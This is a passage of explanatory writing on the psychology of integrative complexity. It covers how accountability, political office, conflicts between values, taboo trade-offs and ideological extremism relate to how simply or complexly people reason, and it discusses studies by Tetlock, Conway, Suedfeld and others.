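Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty, and promised to keep these notes confidential. Some participants expected nothing further, while the rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of the second group that their partner was consistently liberal, told others that their partner was consistently conservative, and told the remainder nothing about their partner's views. Participants also rated each policy on scales that their partner would supposedly see, either before or after writing their notes. The average complexity of the notes was as follows.

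| Expected audience | Notes written before taking a position | Notes written after taking a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views raised complexity by about half a point among people who had not yet taken a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point among those who had. Tetlock and colleagues think that uncommitted people tried to anticipate objections, which could come from any direction, while committed people looked for reasons why they were right. Uncommitted people who knew their partner's views had the easier option of moving towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher ratings are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal partner and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for no partner.

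These are small differences near the bottom of the scale. Personality had no simple effect either. Dogmatism scores on a questionnaire correlated with complexity at −.21, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Social anxiety was more strongly linked to complexity in two of the eight groups (correlations of .38 and .46 in size), but in opposite directions. Anxious people wrote more complex notes if they had not yet taken a position and expected a partner with unknown views, and simpler notes if they had taken a position and expected a conservative partner.

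Participants had been promised that their partner would never read their notes, so they had no need to put on a show in them. Some may have used the notes to rehearse, but expecting an audience seems to have changed what they thought about as well as how they wanted to appear.

The effect may also be less dependable than it looks. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students about abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Students who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know did not write in significantly more complex ways (p = .324, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about a third of the time), but they were more likely to drop out. If those who left were the most worried about criticism, Ploger lost the participants whom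 accountability might have affected most. Many students may also have settled their views on abortion and guns long before the study, which would put them closer to the right-hand column of the table.

In the 1989 experiment, the coders scored structure, as they should, but which opinions went with high scores still depended on the political makeup of the group. The participants were mostly liberal and reported 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. The number of conservative thoughts correlated with complexity at .34, and the number of liberal thoughts at only .07. Conservative thoughts often appeared as qualifications to a liberal argument, and a qualification raises the score. In a mostly conservative group, we might expect liberal thoughts to do the same.

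### Opposition and office

Politicians who attack a policy generally speak more simply than those who have to defend one. Pancer and colleagues (1992) found that Canadian members of parliament from the governing party gave more complex speeches than opposition members. When no party had a majority and the parties needed each other's votes, speeches on both sides became more complex.

Suedfeld and Rank's 1976 study scored the complexity of revolutionary leaders' writing before and after they took power, and compared leaders who kept their position with those who lost it. The successful leaders had written relatively simply during the struggle and with more complexity in government. Those who did not make this change were more likely to lose power or the respect of later generations. This makes sense, since a revolution needs people to agree on what they are against, while a government has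 to divide grain and money among supporters who want different things. Tetlock and others later found a similar pattern among elected leaders.

In the study, the leaders who stayed in power were the ones whose scores changed, which suggests that complexity is not a fixed style. It is less clear that becoming more complex kept them in power. A leader threatened by rivals is under severe stress, and stress lowers complexity, so a low score in office could be an effect of losing power rather than its cause. Successful revolutions that left enough writing to study are also rare, which limits how many leaders can be compared.

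Several things could explain why people become more complex when they take office. They may have simplified on purpose to win and no longer need to. They may be recovering from an exhausting campaign. Or they may be learning, as officials brief them on problems and on other people's views. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock asked whether presidents shift almost immediately, before they have had a chance to learn much about the job. An immediate shift would count against learning but not against recovery, because a campaign also ends on a particular day.

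The Canadian study helps a little with that. As an election approached, but before it was called, the governing party's speeches became more complex and the opposition's became simpler. Both faced the same election, so strain alone should have pushed them in the same direction. American presidents, however, do not become more complex as an election nears. A useful further test would be to follow politicians who lose office, since they have just had all the briefings and should remember them. If their speeches became simpler as soon as they were in opposition, ignorance could hardly be the reason. Suedfeld and colleagues knew of no such study in 2003.

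In their 2019 meta-analysis, *Strategic communication and the integrative complexity-ideology relationship*, Houck and Conway found that the difference in complexity between conservatives and liberals depended on whether they were politicians speaking in public or private citizens. Conservative politicians stood out as simpler. If the two sides simply thought differently, the same difference should appear among private citizens, who have no voters to win over, so Houck and Conway attribute much of it to how politicians choose to communicate. But parties select politicians, who also tend to hold firmer views than other citizens. The texts differ too, since researchers usually score politicians' speeches, whereas private citizens typically write short statements for a study. The meta-analysis therefore makes a strategic explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the others.

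Strategy also explains some cases poorly. A government planning a surprise attack would benefit from sounding reasonable and open to compromise, yet its leaders' statements tend to become less complex beforehand. One could reply that the leaders meant to look determined, but if strategy can explain both simple and complex speeches, no speech could count as evidence against it.

### Conviction and pretence

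All the scores so far measure overall complexity. Conway and colleagues separated dialectical complexity (about opposing views) from elaborative complexity (within one view) because they suspected that many influences affect the two differently.

Three of their 2008 studies (1a, 1b and 2) examined the strength of people's attitudes, meaning how important a topic was to a person, how extreme the person's opinion of it was, and how readily that opinion came to mind. Stronger attitudes went with lower dialectical complexity and higher elaborative complexity. An extreme attitude here means only being strongly for or against something, even a food, so a person can hold one without being an ideological extremist.

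Conway's Cognitive Complexity Lab uses opinions about broccoli to show what the overall score misses. Someone who thinks broccoli has a terrible texture but a great flavour scores 3, and so does someone who thinks it has a terrible texture and a terrible flavour. If a person's dislike hardened and she moved from the first opinion to the second, her dialectical complexity would fall from 3 to 1 and her elaborative complexity would rise from 1 to 3, but her overall score would stay at 3. A researcher with only the overall scores would report that conviction had made no difference to her reasoning.

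In Study 3, people argued for a view they did not hold, and the same thing happened: dialectical complexity went down and elaborative complexity went up. Suppose that the council asks a woman who supports closing Mill Street what she really thinks. She writes:

> Closing the street would keep children from getting hurt. But some shopkeepers would lose their living, and I can't pretend that doesn't matter.

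Then somebody pays her to write against the plan:

> Half the customers come by car, and without them several shops would go under. The buses would also have to use Church Lane, where two can't pass each other.

Both letters would probably score 3 overall, the first for recognising something on each side and the second for developing two separate arguments on one side.

Conway and colleagues found that elaborative complexity rose when people lied. Before this experiment, there was a good case for expecting lies to be simple, because inventing reasons, keeping them consistent and hiding one's real beliefs takes effort, and people under strain generally write more simply. But strain should reduce both kinds of complexity, since it takes effort to develop an argument as well as to consider an opponent's. The writers evidently had effort to spare and put it into building a case, which is why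 Conway and colleagues read the result as strategy. Someone who wants to be believed has good reason to give plenty of support for the claim and none for the other side.

Some strain could still have been present but outweighed by the determination to persuade. The extra elaboration may also have a more innocent cause, since a writer has to spell out arguments that do not come naturally to her. In *The Strategic Manipulation of Linguistic Complexity*, Repke, Conway and Houck (2018) used two models of lying to revisit whether complex language reflects a person's thinking or a strategy of self-presentation. They noted that studies separating the two influences are hard to design and that there is little evidence. Conway co-wrote both papers, so it would be good for another group to study the question.

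The woman paid to write against the plan never mentions children's safety, although she finds that consideration decisive. Her low dialectical score can't be due to ignorance of the other side, because she agrees with that side herself. A sincere opponent with strong feelings could have written the same letter. Low dialectical and high elaborative complexity can therefore come from conviction or pretence, and a coder who has only the text cannot tell which.

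The two kinds of complexity can still help to distinguish strain from the defence of a position. *Social Ecology of Complex Thinking* scored political speeches from nine countries between 1990 and 2023 and from all 50 American states between 2000 and 2023. Speeches were less complex where resources were scarcer. In a nationwide survey, Americans who were more aware of such pressures also wrote less complex statements of opinion. The paper examined the two kinds of complexity separately and concluded that strain probably played a part in all three studies, and that people in the survey were also defending their beliefs. These are correlations, and poor places differ from rich ones in many other ways, but they suggest that strain and the defence of a position can operate together.

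### What a scorer would need

To learn how the man who scored 1 thinks, the council would need to read his writing on several topics, preferably including some on which he has no fixed opinion. If he also scored 1 on schools, taxes and his own career, a lasting style would be a reasonable explanation. It would make more sense to look for a reason specific to Mill Street if he scored 1 only on that topic. Coders should score dialectical and elaborative complexity separately for each text.

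They would also need private statements on the same topics from the same period. If he wrote in his diary that the shops worried him, his letter to the council was simple by choice. Of five studies of leaders that Suedfeld and colleagues list, two found the difference between public and private statements that would be expected if leaders adjusted their complexity strategically, and three did not. Private writing is an imperfect check because eminent people know that historians may read their diaries, and even a confidential meeting has an audience. Public figures' words may also have been written by someone else. This may matter less than one would think, since a 1983 study found no difference in average complexity between the prepared and spontaneous speeches of Canadian prime ministers, and leaders often choose their speechwriters and correct their work.

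Finally, a scorer needs the same author's earlier scores from ordinary conditions as a baseline. Suppose two ministers each average 1.8 in their speeches this month. If one has averaged 1.8 for years and the other has averaged 3.2, only the second has changed, so the second minister's health, workload, audience and intentions are worth looking into.

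## How conflict between values leads to complex reasoning

Philip Tetlock proposed the value pluralism model to explain why someone would reason in a complex way about one issue and simply about another in the same week. Stress, an audience or a new job don't explain this difference very well, because they can change how a person writes about almost anything. According to the model, people reason in complex ways when an issue creates a conflict between values they hold about equally dear. If the model is right, a text's complexity is partly evidence of what its author values.

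### Why equal values take more work

Tetlock, in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (1984), set out most of the argument before testing it on politicians, and he developed it further in 1986. It goes like this:

1. People's political opinions rest on a few basic values, and policies often serve one value at the expense of another.
2. People dislike admitting this, because such conflicts are hard to think through and painful, and in politics it can be embarrassing to say what you would sacrifice.
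3. They therefore resolve the conflict in the easiest way they can.
4. If one value is much stronger, they can play down the weaker one or talk up the stronger one.
5. If both values are strong and about equal, neither tactic is convincing. People then have to distinguish a policy's effects on each value and work out how much of one to give up for the other.

The idea that people look for the easiest way out comes from the psychologist Robert Abelson's 1959 work on how people deal with clashing beliefs. Playing down a value is called "denial", and talking up its rival is called "bolstering". A resident of Mill Street who cares a lot about children's safety and little about trade can say that the shops will manage (denial) and that nothing matters more than a child's life (bolstering). Her neighbour, who cares about both, doesn't believe the shops will manage, so she has to consider how closing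 the street would affect each (differentiation) and then look for a rule such as closing it only in school hours (integration).

Bolstering makes the model harder to test, because a well-developed case for one side can raise the overall complexity score. The model is therefore specifically about dialectical complexity, which psychologists didn't score separately until 2008.

The argument also assumes that people have no ready exchange rate between the two values. Someone who had one could care about safety and trade equally and still decide in a moment by adding up the units of each. Tetlock (2000), in *Coping With Trade-Offs*, points out that psychologists often portray people as nearly incapable of making trade-offs, while economists observe them doing so every time they walk down a supermarket aisle. The two views can be reconciled, because shoppers have had years of practice at trading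 price against quality, but hardly anyone has practice at trading injuries against shop takings. The model should therefore work best for values that people rarely have to trade.

To apply this to politics, Tetlock borrowed from Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist who thought that everyone holds the same fairly small set of values but ranks them differently. Rokeach classified the main ideologies of the twentieth century by the importance they attach to freedom and equality.

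| | Equality matters a lot | Equality matters little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Freedom matters a lot** | Democratic socialism | Laissez-faire capitalism |
| **Freedom matters little** | Communism | Fascism |

The two values often conflict, especially over economic policy. Tetlock quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who noted that a truly egalitarian society would make people take whichever jobs most raised the incomes of the poor, which would limit the freedom of everyone but the poorest person. A communist or a laissez-faire capitalist can resolve this conflict quickly, and a fascist need not care about it. Only people in the top left-hand corner of the table find it hard to resolve. Tetlock also puts liberals there, so he expects complexity to be highest somewhat to the left of centre and to fall in both directions from there. On this view, extremists reason simply when one value dominates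 their ideology, not merely because they are far from the political centre.

### The 1986 test

Ideology is a crude guide to what a particular person values, so in *A Value Pluralism Model of Ideological Reasoning* (1986), Tetlock asked participants to rank basic values by importance. They also wrote down their thoughts on policy issues, each of which set a different pair of those values in conflict. Three things predicted the complexity of what a person wrote about an issue: how similarly she had ranked the two values involved, how important she considered them on average, and the interaction between similarity and importance.

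In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Suppose three people rank Rokeach's list of 18 values, with 1 as the most important, and then write about whether the police should be able to read private messages without a warrant. This question sets freedom against national security. We can measure the similarity of the two values' ranks as 17 minus the gap between them, and the values' importance as 18 minus their average rank, so that higher numbers mean more of each.

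| Person | Rank of freedom | Rank of national security | Similarity | Importance | Similarity × importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 16 | 15.5 | 248 |
| Ben | 2 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Clare | 15 | 16 | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |

Anna should write in the most complex way, because she cares about both values and can't easily dismiss either. Ben can say that the police have no business reading people's messages and leave it there. Clare's ranks are as close together as Anna's, but she cares more about a comfortable life and a dozen other things, so the conflict hardly troubles her. If we only added similarity to importance, Clare's total would be 59% of Anna's. When we multiply them, it is 16%, which fits the idea that a close contest produces hard thinking only if the person cares about the contestants. (Tetlock estimated from his data how much weight each predictor deserved.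 The numbers here only illustrate how an interaction works.)

Ben and Clare might write equally simple paragraphs for different reasons, so a coder couldn't tell from the score whether the writer was devoted to one of the values or indifferent to both. Anna's reasoning won't always be complex either. If she ranks a world of beauty 17th, she should write simply about whether the council may tell people what colour to paint their houses, because that issue sets beauty against freedom and she finds the choice easy.

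Ranks are a limited measure because they don't allow ties or show how far apart two values are. Anna's second and third choices might be almost equal or far apart. The gap and the average also constrain each other. If two values are 14 places apart, their average rank must be between 8 and 11. Nobody can have both a large gap and a very high average, so the data can't show how such a person would reason.

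### A success in Seoul and a failure elsewhere

Koo and Min (2001), in *Integrative Complexity of Reasoning*, repeated the test at Seoul National University, again using policy issues that set pairs of basic values against each other. The same three things predicted complexity. After Koo and Min controlled for how much the values at stake conflicted for each person, being liberal or conservative made little further difference. This fits Tetlock's view that ideology affects complexity through values. The case for his view is stronger because the results held in a country whose politics didn't grow out of the European quarrels that Rokeach had in mind.

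In a second study, Koo and Min gave some people a role that made them highly accountable for their decisions, and those people reasoned in more complex ways. People who reasoned in more complex ways also negotiated more integrative agreements, which benefited both sides more.

Myyry (2002), in *Everyday value conflicts and integrative complexity of thought*, tested the model on everyday conflicts with 126 university students of social science, business and technology, but the results did not support it. She also tested Suedfeld's idea that people ration mental effort, expecting more complex reasoning about personal issues than about professional or general ones. The women's answers partly confirmed this, but the men's did not.

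The sample may have been too small. A study of 126 people would detect a correlation of .25 about four times in five, but would miss one of .15 more often than not. Or the model may work for public policy, where people argue in terms of broad values, but not for personal decisions such as whether to tell a friend that her husband is lying to her. That decision depends on the friend, the husband and the lie, and may have little to do with how much a person values honesty in general.

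There is some evidence for the second explanation. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, surveyed 225 residents of Victoria, British Columbia, and then another 284, about situations in which protecting the environment conflicted with economic gain. The importance people gave each value changed with the details of the situation, most of all with how soon the environmental damage would happen, but also with whether their own interests were at stake. It changed less for people who held the value strongly. So how someone ranks two values in the abstract is only a rough guide to how strongly they will feel about each in a particular choice.

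One of Heath's results is hard to reconcile with Tetlock's prediction that people who hold both values strongly will feel torn and pay close attention to the circumstances. These people were mostly guided by their concern for the environment and took less notice of the circumstances. Heath calls the result inconclusive, and the survey measured how people rated values, not how they reasoned. Still, the result suggests that people with two strong values sometimes follow just one of them.

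Heath also describes work by Valerie Braithwaite that helps explain people like Clare. Braithwaite compared people who held both of two sets of values strongly with people who held neither strongly. The second group was the most likely to say that their decision "depends on the situation". In a written answer, that remark would score a 2 unless the writer explained what the decision depended on. Lacking strong values may therefore produce a little noncommittal complexity, though Braithwaite's comparison relied on a single question.

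Myyry did find that complexity was related to which values people held. Students who wrote in more complex ways cared more about self-transcendence, a group of values concerning the welfare of other people and nature, while students who wrote more simply cared more about power and achievement. The more complex writers also scored higher on emotional empathy. *Component of morality*, Myyry's doctoral dissertation (2003), reports the same link with self-transcendence. Someone who feels for other people would plausibly notice more than one side of a dispute, even without ranking two values equally.

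### Ways of avoiding the choice

People torn between two values can still avoid reasoning through the conflict. A council that can't bear to choose between children and shopkeepers might commission another traffic survey or refer Mill Street to the county. It could also close the street and call this a "vibrancy scheme" that benefits everyone.

*Revising the value pluralism model of ideological reasoning* (Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner, 1996) changed the model to take account of this. In the revised version, as Heath summarises it, equal and important values lead to complex reasoning only if the trade-off is socially acceptable and the person has to answer to an audience that makes her want to be accurate and careful. Otherwise she will look for a way to avoid the trade-off. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) lists some of the ways officials do this: they leave the decision to a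 little-known committee, obscure it with appeals to values that everyone shares, put it off, or pass it to somebody else.

Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger (1994) in which people did the last two. Participants played regulators at the US Food and Drug Administration who had to decide about a drug against blood clots. The drug was already on the market in some cases and not yet approved in others. The researchers varied how many people its side effects would kill (none, 100 or 300) and how many it would save (300, 600 or 900), and said that nobody could know in advance who would live or die. Some participants decided anonymously, while others expected to answer for their decision in public.

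Participants became much keener to put off a decision for a year, the maximum allowed, when they were publicly accountable and had to decide whether to admit a drug that would kill some people but save more. The researchers had told them there was almost no chance of anyone finding a safer drug in that time. Many more also referred the decision to a fictitious "Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis" when they could.

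In the 1989 accountability experiment, uncommitted people reasoned more complexly when they had an audience. They could hope to satisfy an unknown partner by anticipating objections. The mock regulators could not hope to satisfy their audience this way, because either decision would leave them responsible for deaths. An audience may therefore encourage complex reasoning when a careful answer is likely to be well received, but evasion when every answer will anger someone.

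The participants who reasoned in more complex ways were especially uncomfortable with both options. So a person can dread a trade-off because they understand it well, and then call for more research instead of choosing.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some trade-offs make people angry just to hear about them. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for ordinary goods such as money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, add that a whole community usually treats the value as infinitely important. A sacred value needn't be religious; many people hold racial equality sacred, and many hold individual liberty sacred. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when somebody offers to buy a vote or a child.

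In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked various political activists to react to routine trades, such as paying for a house or a gardener, and to taboo trades, which involved paying for things that Americans may not legally sell, such as body organs, babies and votes. People responded to the taboo trades with moral outrage, which the researchers defined as a combination of harsh judgements of the character of the person making the trade, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish or shun that person. This experiment and a second one also found "moral cleansing", in which people who have merely considered a taboo trade act to reaffirm their values.

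People disagree about what should be for sale. In earlier pilot research that Fiske and Tetlock describe, trade in votes and organs offended libertarians less than it offended liberals, conservatives or radical socialists, while ordinary market transactions offended the socialists most. Sacred values are also less absolute than their holders claim. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict their declarations. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade once someone redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

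A tragic choice can leave a person thoroughly torn and still produce a simple text. Fiske and Tetlock give the example of a soldier whose mother is dying and who could visit her only by deserting his post in wartime. Suppose he writes to his sister:

> I can't come. I gave my word to these men and I will not leave them. Please don't ask me again.

This would score 1. He hasn't mentioned his duty to his mother, although he may think of little else. He might have written this instead:

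> I can't leave these men, and I can't let Mother die without me there.

That would probably score 3. To score 5, he would have to say how the two duties relate, for example how likely an attack would have to be before his comrades needed him more than his mother did. Many people would find such a comparison repellent, and he might too. Fiske and Tetlock explain why with the phrase "to compare is to destroy." A son who works out how much being at his mother's deathbed is worth no longer sees himself as a good son.

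The original model wrongly predicts exceptionally complex reasoning here. If loyalty to his comrades and love of his mother were the soldier's two highest values, he would get 264 in the last column of the table above, the highest possible figure. His simple writing is consistent with the revised model. Fiske and Tetlock also report that average scores in studies of politicians rarely reach the levels that indicate integration, so even ordinary political conflicts usually get people no further than acknowledging both sides.

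The revision makes the model more realistic but harder to refute. If someone torn between two values writes in a complex way, the original argument explains it, and if he writes simply, the revised model can attribute this to a taboo trade-off or an unforgiving audience. To test the revised model fairly, researchers would have to do two things before scoring any answers: find out which trade-offs offend each participant, and decide who will read the answers.

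### Which comes first

In Tetlock's account, Anna reasons in a complex way because she cares about both freedom and security. But a person's style of thinking could also shape their values. Tetlock describes an older theory, from studies of the "authoritarian personality" published in 1950, that some people find ambiguity threatening and adopt extremely conservative opinions partly to avoid it. We can extend this idea to any ideology with one dominant value. Perhaps Ben can't stand hard choices and has put freedom far above security to avoid making them. He would have the unequal values and simple reasoning that Tetlock predicts, but his style of thinking would have come first.

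The best evidence against this comes from comparing what the same person writes about different issues. If Ben just dislikes ambiguity, he should write simply about all of them. If Tetlock is right, Ben's writing should become more complex when an issue sets freedom against whatever he ranks first or third. Tetlock's test and the Korean one both predicted complexity from the value conflict on each issue, which favours the view that values influence complexity.

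The use of rankings strengthens this point. Everyone who ranks 18 values uses each place exactly once, so the average gap across all 153 possible pairs is the same for everyone, about 6.3 places. Ben can rank freedom far from security only by ranking it closer to something else. A general dislike of ambiguity can't widen all the gaps in his ranking, so it could produce the observed pattern only if it affected the particular pairs that the researchers chose. For the same reason, a fanatic who cares about one value and someone who cares about all eighteen could give identical rankings.

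Thinking about an issue might also change how people rank the values involved. Heath cites several studies that tested this by having people rank their values before and after writing about an issue, or after analysing why particular values matter. If Anna ranked security third because she had just spent twenty minutes writing about terrorism, her reasoning would have affected her values. Researchers can deal with this by collecting the rankings a few weeks before the writing.

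An experiment could settle more. Researchers might ask half of a group of people like Ben to list reasons why national security matters, and the other half to do the same for an irrelevant value, such as a world of beauty. Then everyone would write about police access to messages. If the first half's writing was more complex, the exercise must have caused it. But listing reasons for security also gives people like Ben arguments they can repeat without believing them, so the researchers would need to check whether the exercise made people care more about security, and whether complexity rose mainly among those who did.

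Finding out where people's values come from would take much longer. Researchers could measure how teenagers cope with ambiguity before they have settled political opinions, and see years later whether those who disliked it had come to hold one dominant value. They should ask people to rate each value rather than rank them, because ratings let a person show that they care about every value or about only one.

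*Identity Conflicts and Value Pluralism*, a paper about religious psychoanalytic therapists, suggests that values can also shape thinking over the long term. It proposes that living with two commitments that seem to conflict can lead people to think in more pluralist ways and accept other cultures more readily. But these therapists may have been comfortable with ambiguity from the start, since a believer who couldn't tolerate contradiction would probably not have become a psychoanalyst, or would have given up either the faith or the profession by now.

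## Whether political extremists reason more simply

If the value pluralism model is right, many political extremists should reason simply, because one value dominates many extreme ideologies. Other theories predict this for different reasons, and one predicts the opposite. Nearly all the research concerns ideological rather than violent extremism, and its subjects are mostly voters and elected politicians.

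### Four predictions

According to the rigidity-of-the-right theory, which came from the authoritarian personality studies, extreme conservatism appeals to people who find ambiguity threatening. If so, complexity should fall steadily from left to right, and the far left should be at least as complex as the moderate left. Much questionnaire research is consistent with this. Deverson, Delfabbro and Balzan (2026), in *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs*, cite a meta-analysis of 133,796 people in 14 countries in which conservatives were more dogmatic than liberals and less tolerant of uncertainty. But questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and Burger (2024), in *Political Ideology and Attitudinal Ambivalence*, suggests that people on the left may care more about appearing flexible.

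Critics in the 1950s objected that communists could be just as dogmatic as fascists. Their view, known as the similarity of ideologues, is that true believers think alike whatever they believe in, so complexity should be highest in the middle and fall equally towards both extremes. In *Psychological Features of Extreme Political Ideologies*, Van Prooijen and Krouwel (2019) defend a modern version, arguing that distress pushes people towards extreme ideologies, whose black-and-white picture of society makes them overconfident and intolerant.

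The value pluralism model also predicts low complexity at both political extremes, but it puts the peak left of centre, where people are thought to care strongly about both freedom and equality.

Context theory, which Jim Sidanius developed in the 1980s, predicts that extremists reason in more complex ways than moderates because politics matters more to them. Someone who wants to abolish private property often has to defend the idea, and probably reads a lot to do so. People rarely ask moderates to explain their opinions, which they may have picked up from those around them.

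| Theory | Far left | Moderate left | Moderate right | Far right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigidity of the right | High | High | Lower | Lowest |
| Similarity of ideologues | Low | High | High | Low |
| Value pluralism model | Low | Highest | Middling | Low |
| Context theory | High | Low | Low | High |

To tell these theories apart, researchers need people from all four columns. Tetlock found in 1983 that very conservative US senators gave simpler speeches than moderate or liberal ones, but three of the four theories predict this result. Speeches from the far left would have helped to separate the theories, but the Senate had no real far left.

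### Interviews with British politicians

The British House of Commons had far-left members. In 1967 the political scientist Robert Putnam and two assistants interviewed 93 of 110 members he had picked at random. The interviews were confidential and averaged 75 minutes, and some politicians used them to criticise their own parties. Tetlock obtained the transcripts and took ten random passages from each of 89 members. Three coders scored the passages without knowing who had said them or what Tetlock expected to find.

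He sorted the members by party and by their views on state control of the economy. The 12 extreme socialists wanted the state to control all major industry, and the 12 extreme conservatives wanted it to control almost nothing. The 41 moderate socialists and 24 moderate conservatives wanted limited changes or none.

Extreme socialists averaged 2.17 for integrative complexity, moderate socialists 3.07, moderate conservatives 2.65 and extreme conservatives 1.97. The difference between the two extreme groups could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were all statistically significant. The value pluralism model predicts this pattern. The rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis can't explain why extreme socialists scored so much lower than moderate ones, and the similarity-of-ideologues hypothesis can't explain why moderate socialists scored higher than moderate conservatives.

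The differences were also very large. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.44 within groups, so moderate and extreme socialists were about two standard deviations apart, and moderate and extreme conservatives about one and a half.

Labour was in government in 1967, which may have raised the moderate socialists' scores, because governing politicians tend to speak in more complex ways than their opponents. Tetlock replied that the extreme socialists also belonged to the governing party, yet scored lower than moderate conservatives in opposition. This reply is good but incomplete, because a left-wing Labour member who thought the government was betraying socialism was effectively in opposition.

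Another difficulty is that Putnam's team judged each member's economic views from an answer in the same interview that supplied the passages scored for complexity. Suppose a member said that the state should take over industry "except where private firms are plainly doing better". The exception would make him sound both more moderate and more complex than a colleague who left it out. Few of the ten passages can have come from that answer, so this overlap probably can't explain a gap of two standard deviations, but it may have widened the gap.

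The study's main weakness is that nobody asked these politicians how much they valued freedom or equality. Tetlock took their priorities from Rokeach's classification of ideologies, and acknowledged in a footnote that later studies would have to measure them. Some extreme socialists may have cared passionately about freedom and thought that workers would never have it under private ownership. The study is good evidence that politicians far from the centre spoke more simply in private, but weaker evidence that their values were the reason.

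Complexity also correlated with tolerance of opposing views (.52), and Tetlock considered whether extremists might just be tough-minded people who dislike disagreement. The differences in complexity between the groups remained highly significant after he controlled for tolerance. Tough-mindedness also wouldn't explain why moderate socialists outscored moderate conservatives, since neither group is supposed to be more tough-minded.

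### Results that don't fit

In *The measurement of cognitive complexity and its relationship with political extremism* (2003), Alain Van Hiel and Ivan Mervielde found positive correlations between extremism and complexity in three samples, as context theory predicts. They also found that different measures of complexity agreed only weakly with one another.

The weak agreement between tests of complexity may be the more important result, because it means two studies could reach opposite findings without either being wrong. Extremism could not correlate at .3 with one test and −.3 with another if the tests correlated with each other at .9, but it easily could if they correlate at only .2. Extremists might therefore be complex by one test and simple by another, and we would learn more by asking what each test measures than by counting the studies on each side.

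Strong attitudes go with less dialectical complexity and more elaborative complexity, and the same could be true of political extremism. A well-read extremist's overall score could therefore be higher or lower than a moderate's. If extremists show this pattern, context theory would be right that they have thought more about politics, and the value pluralism model would be right that they are less torn between values. Researchers could test this by scoring the two kinds of complexity separately for people across the political spectrum.

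The rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis has less support when researchers vary the topic. Conway, Gornick and colleagues' *Are Conservatives Really More Simple-Minded than Liberals?* (2016) found that liberals and conservatives were about equally complex overall across many topics. According to In-Mind, the paper's three studies that scored integrative complexity had over 2,000 participants, compared with 307 in all the integrative complexity studies in the best-known earlier meta-analysis. A fourth study used a dogmatism questionnaire, and liberals scored as more dogmatic than conservatives when small wording changes brought a liberal subject to mind.

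One of the studies scored the 2004 US presidential candidates for complexity. Reason's *Liberals Are Simple-Minded* lists George W. Bush as more complex on religion, terrorism, stem cells, health care and affirmative action, and John Kerry as more complex on Iraq, foreign policy, the economy, abortion and education. Tetlock had predicted differences of this kind in 1984. He expected conservatives to find it hard to choose between freedom and national security, and people on the left to find it hard to choose between equality and economic growth. Bush's complexity on terrorism and Kerry's on the economy fit this prediction well. But after seeing the scores, one could easily invent a value conflict for either man on most of the other topics. The researchers also scored only five paragraphs per candidate on each topic. If a speaker's paragraphs typically score a point away from his average,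 the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.63, so some of the topics may be on the wrong list.

These studies compare left with right and mostly used student participants, so they can't show whether extremists reason differently from moderates. But Reason reports that liberals and conservatives showed roughly equally simple reasoning on topics they felt strongly about. This suggests that if extremists feel strongly about more topics than moderates do, their reasoning should be simpler on average, even if they reason as well as anyone else about topics they care less about.

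Conway considers the question open. He told In-Mind readers that his results might be an anomaly, and that some of his own work on American presidents suggests conservatives reason more simply. The Psychologist also noted that the studies don't address other evidence, such as conservatives' reported dislike of ambiguous art. Conway also looked for bias among people who had scored texts in his laboratory. All eight who replied, including Conway himself, leaned left. The most liberal of them gave liberal politicians slightly higher scores than the more moderate coders did, although nobody had told them who the speakers were. The difference was tiny, but researchers in this field debate effects that small.

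### Whether extremists' values are further apart

Tetlock had to assume that extremists care much more about some values than others. Rigoli (2022), in *Political Extremism and a Generalized Propensity to Discriminate Among Values*, tested this by asking people to rate their values. He proposes that the importance a person gives to a value is the product of two numbers:

importance = β × inclination

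The inclination is how strongly the person is drawn to that value (positive) or put off by it (negative). β is the same for all of a person's values and determines how sharply she distinguishes among them. Suppose two people both have an inclination of −1 towards wealth and 2 towards equality. With a β of 0.5, the first person's ratings are −0.5 and 1, which are 1.5 apart. With a β of 2, the second person's ratings are −2 and 4, which are 6 apart, so he sounds far more committed despite having the same inclinations. Rigoli predicted that extremists on both sides would have a higher β, even for values that have little to do with politics, such as pleasure and novelty.

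Nobody can observe β directly, so Rigoli used the spread of a person's ratings as a proxy. But the spread can also be wide because a person prefers some families of values to others. Someone who gives low ratings to wealth, authority and social power, and high ratings to everything concerned with kindness, will have a wide spread whatever her β. Rigoli therefore grouped the values into ten families, controlled for each person's average rating of each family, and tested whether the remaining spread was associated with political extremism. He measured extremism by how far from the midpoint people placed themselves on a left–right scale.

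| Sample | People | Correlation with extremism | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 300 | .174 | 3.0% |
| United States | 450 | .150 | 2.3% |
| Italy | 1,699 | .106 | 1.1% |
| 29 European countries | 49,519 | .096 | 0.9% |

The correlation is positive in all four studies and unlikely to be due to chance in any of them. In the European data, it was statistically significant in 24 of the 29 countries, though in Hungary it was slightly negative. The correlation is also small, and smallest in the European study, the only one with representative samples. The best estimate for the general population is therefore probably about .1.

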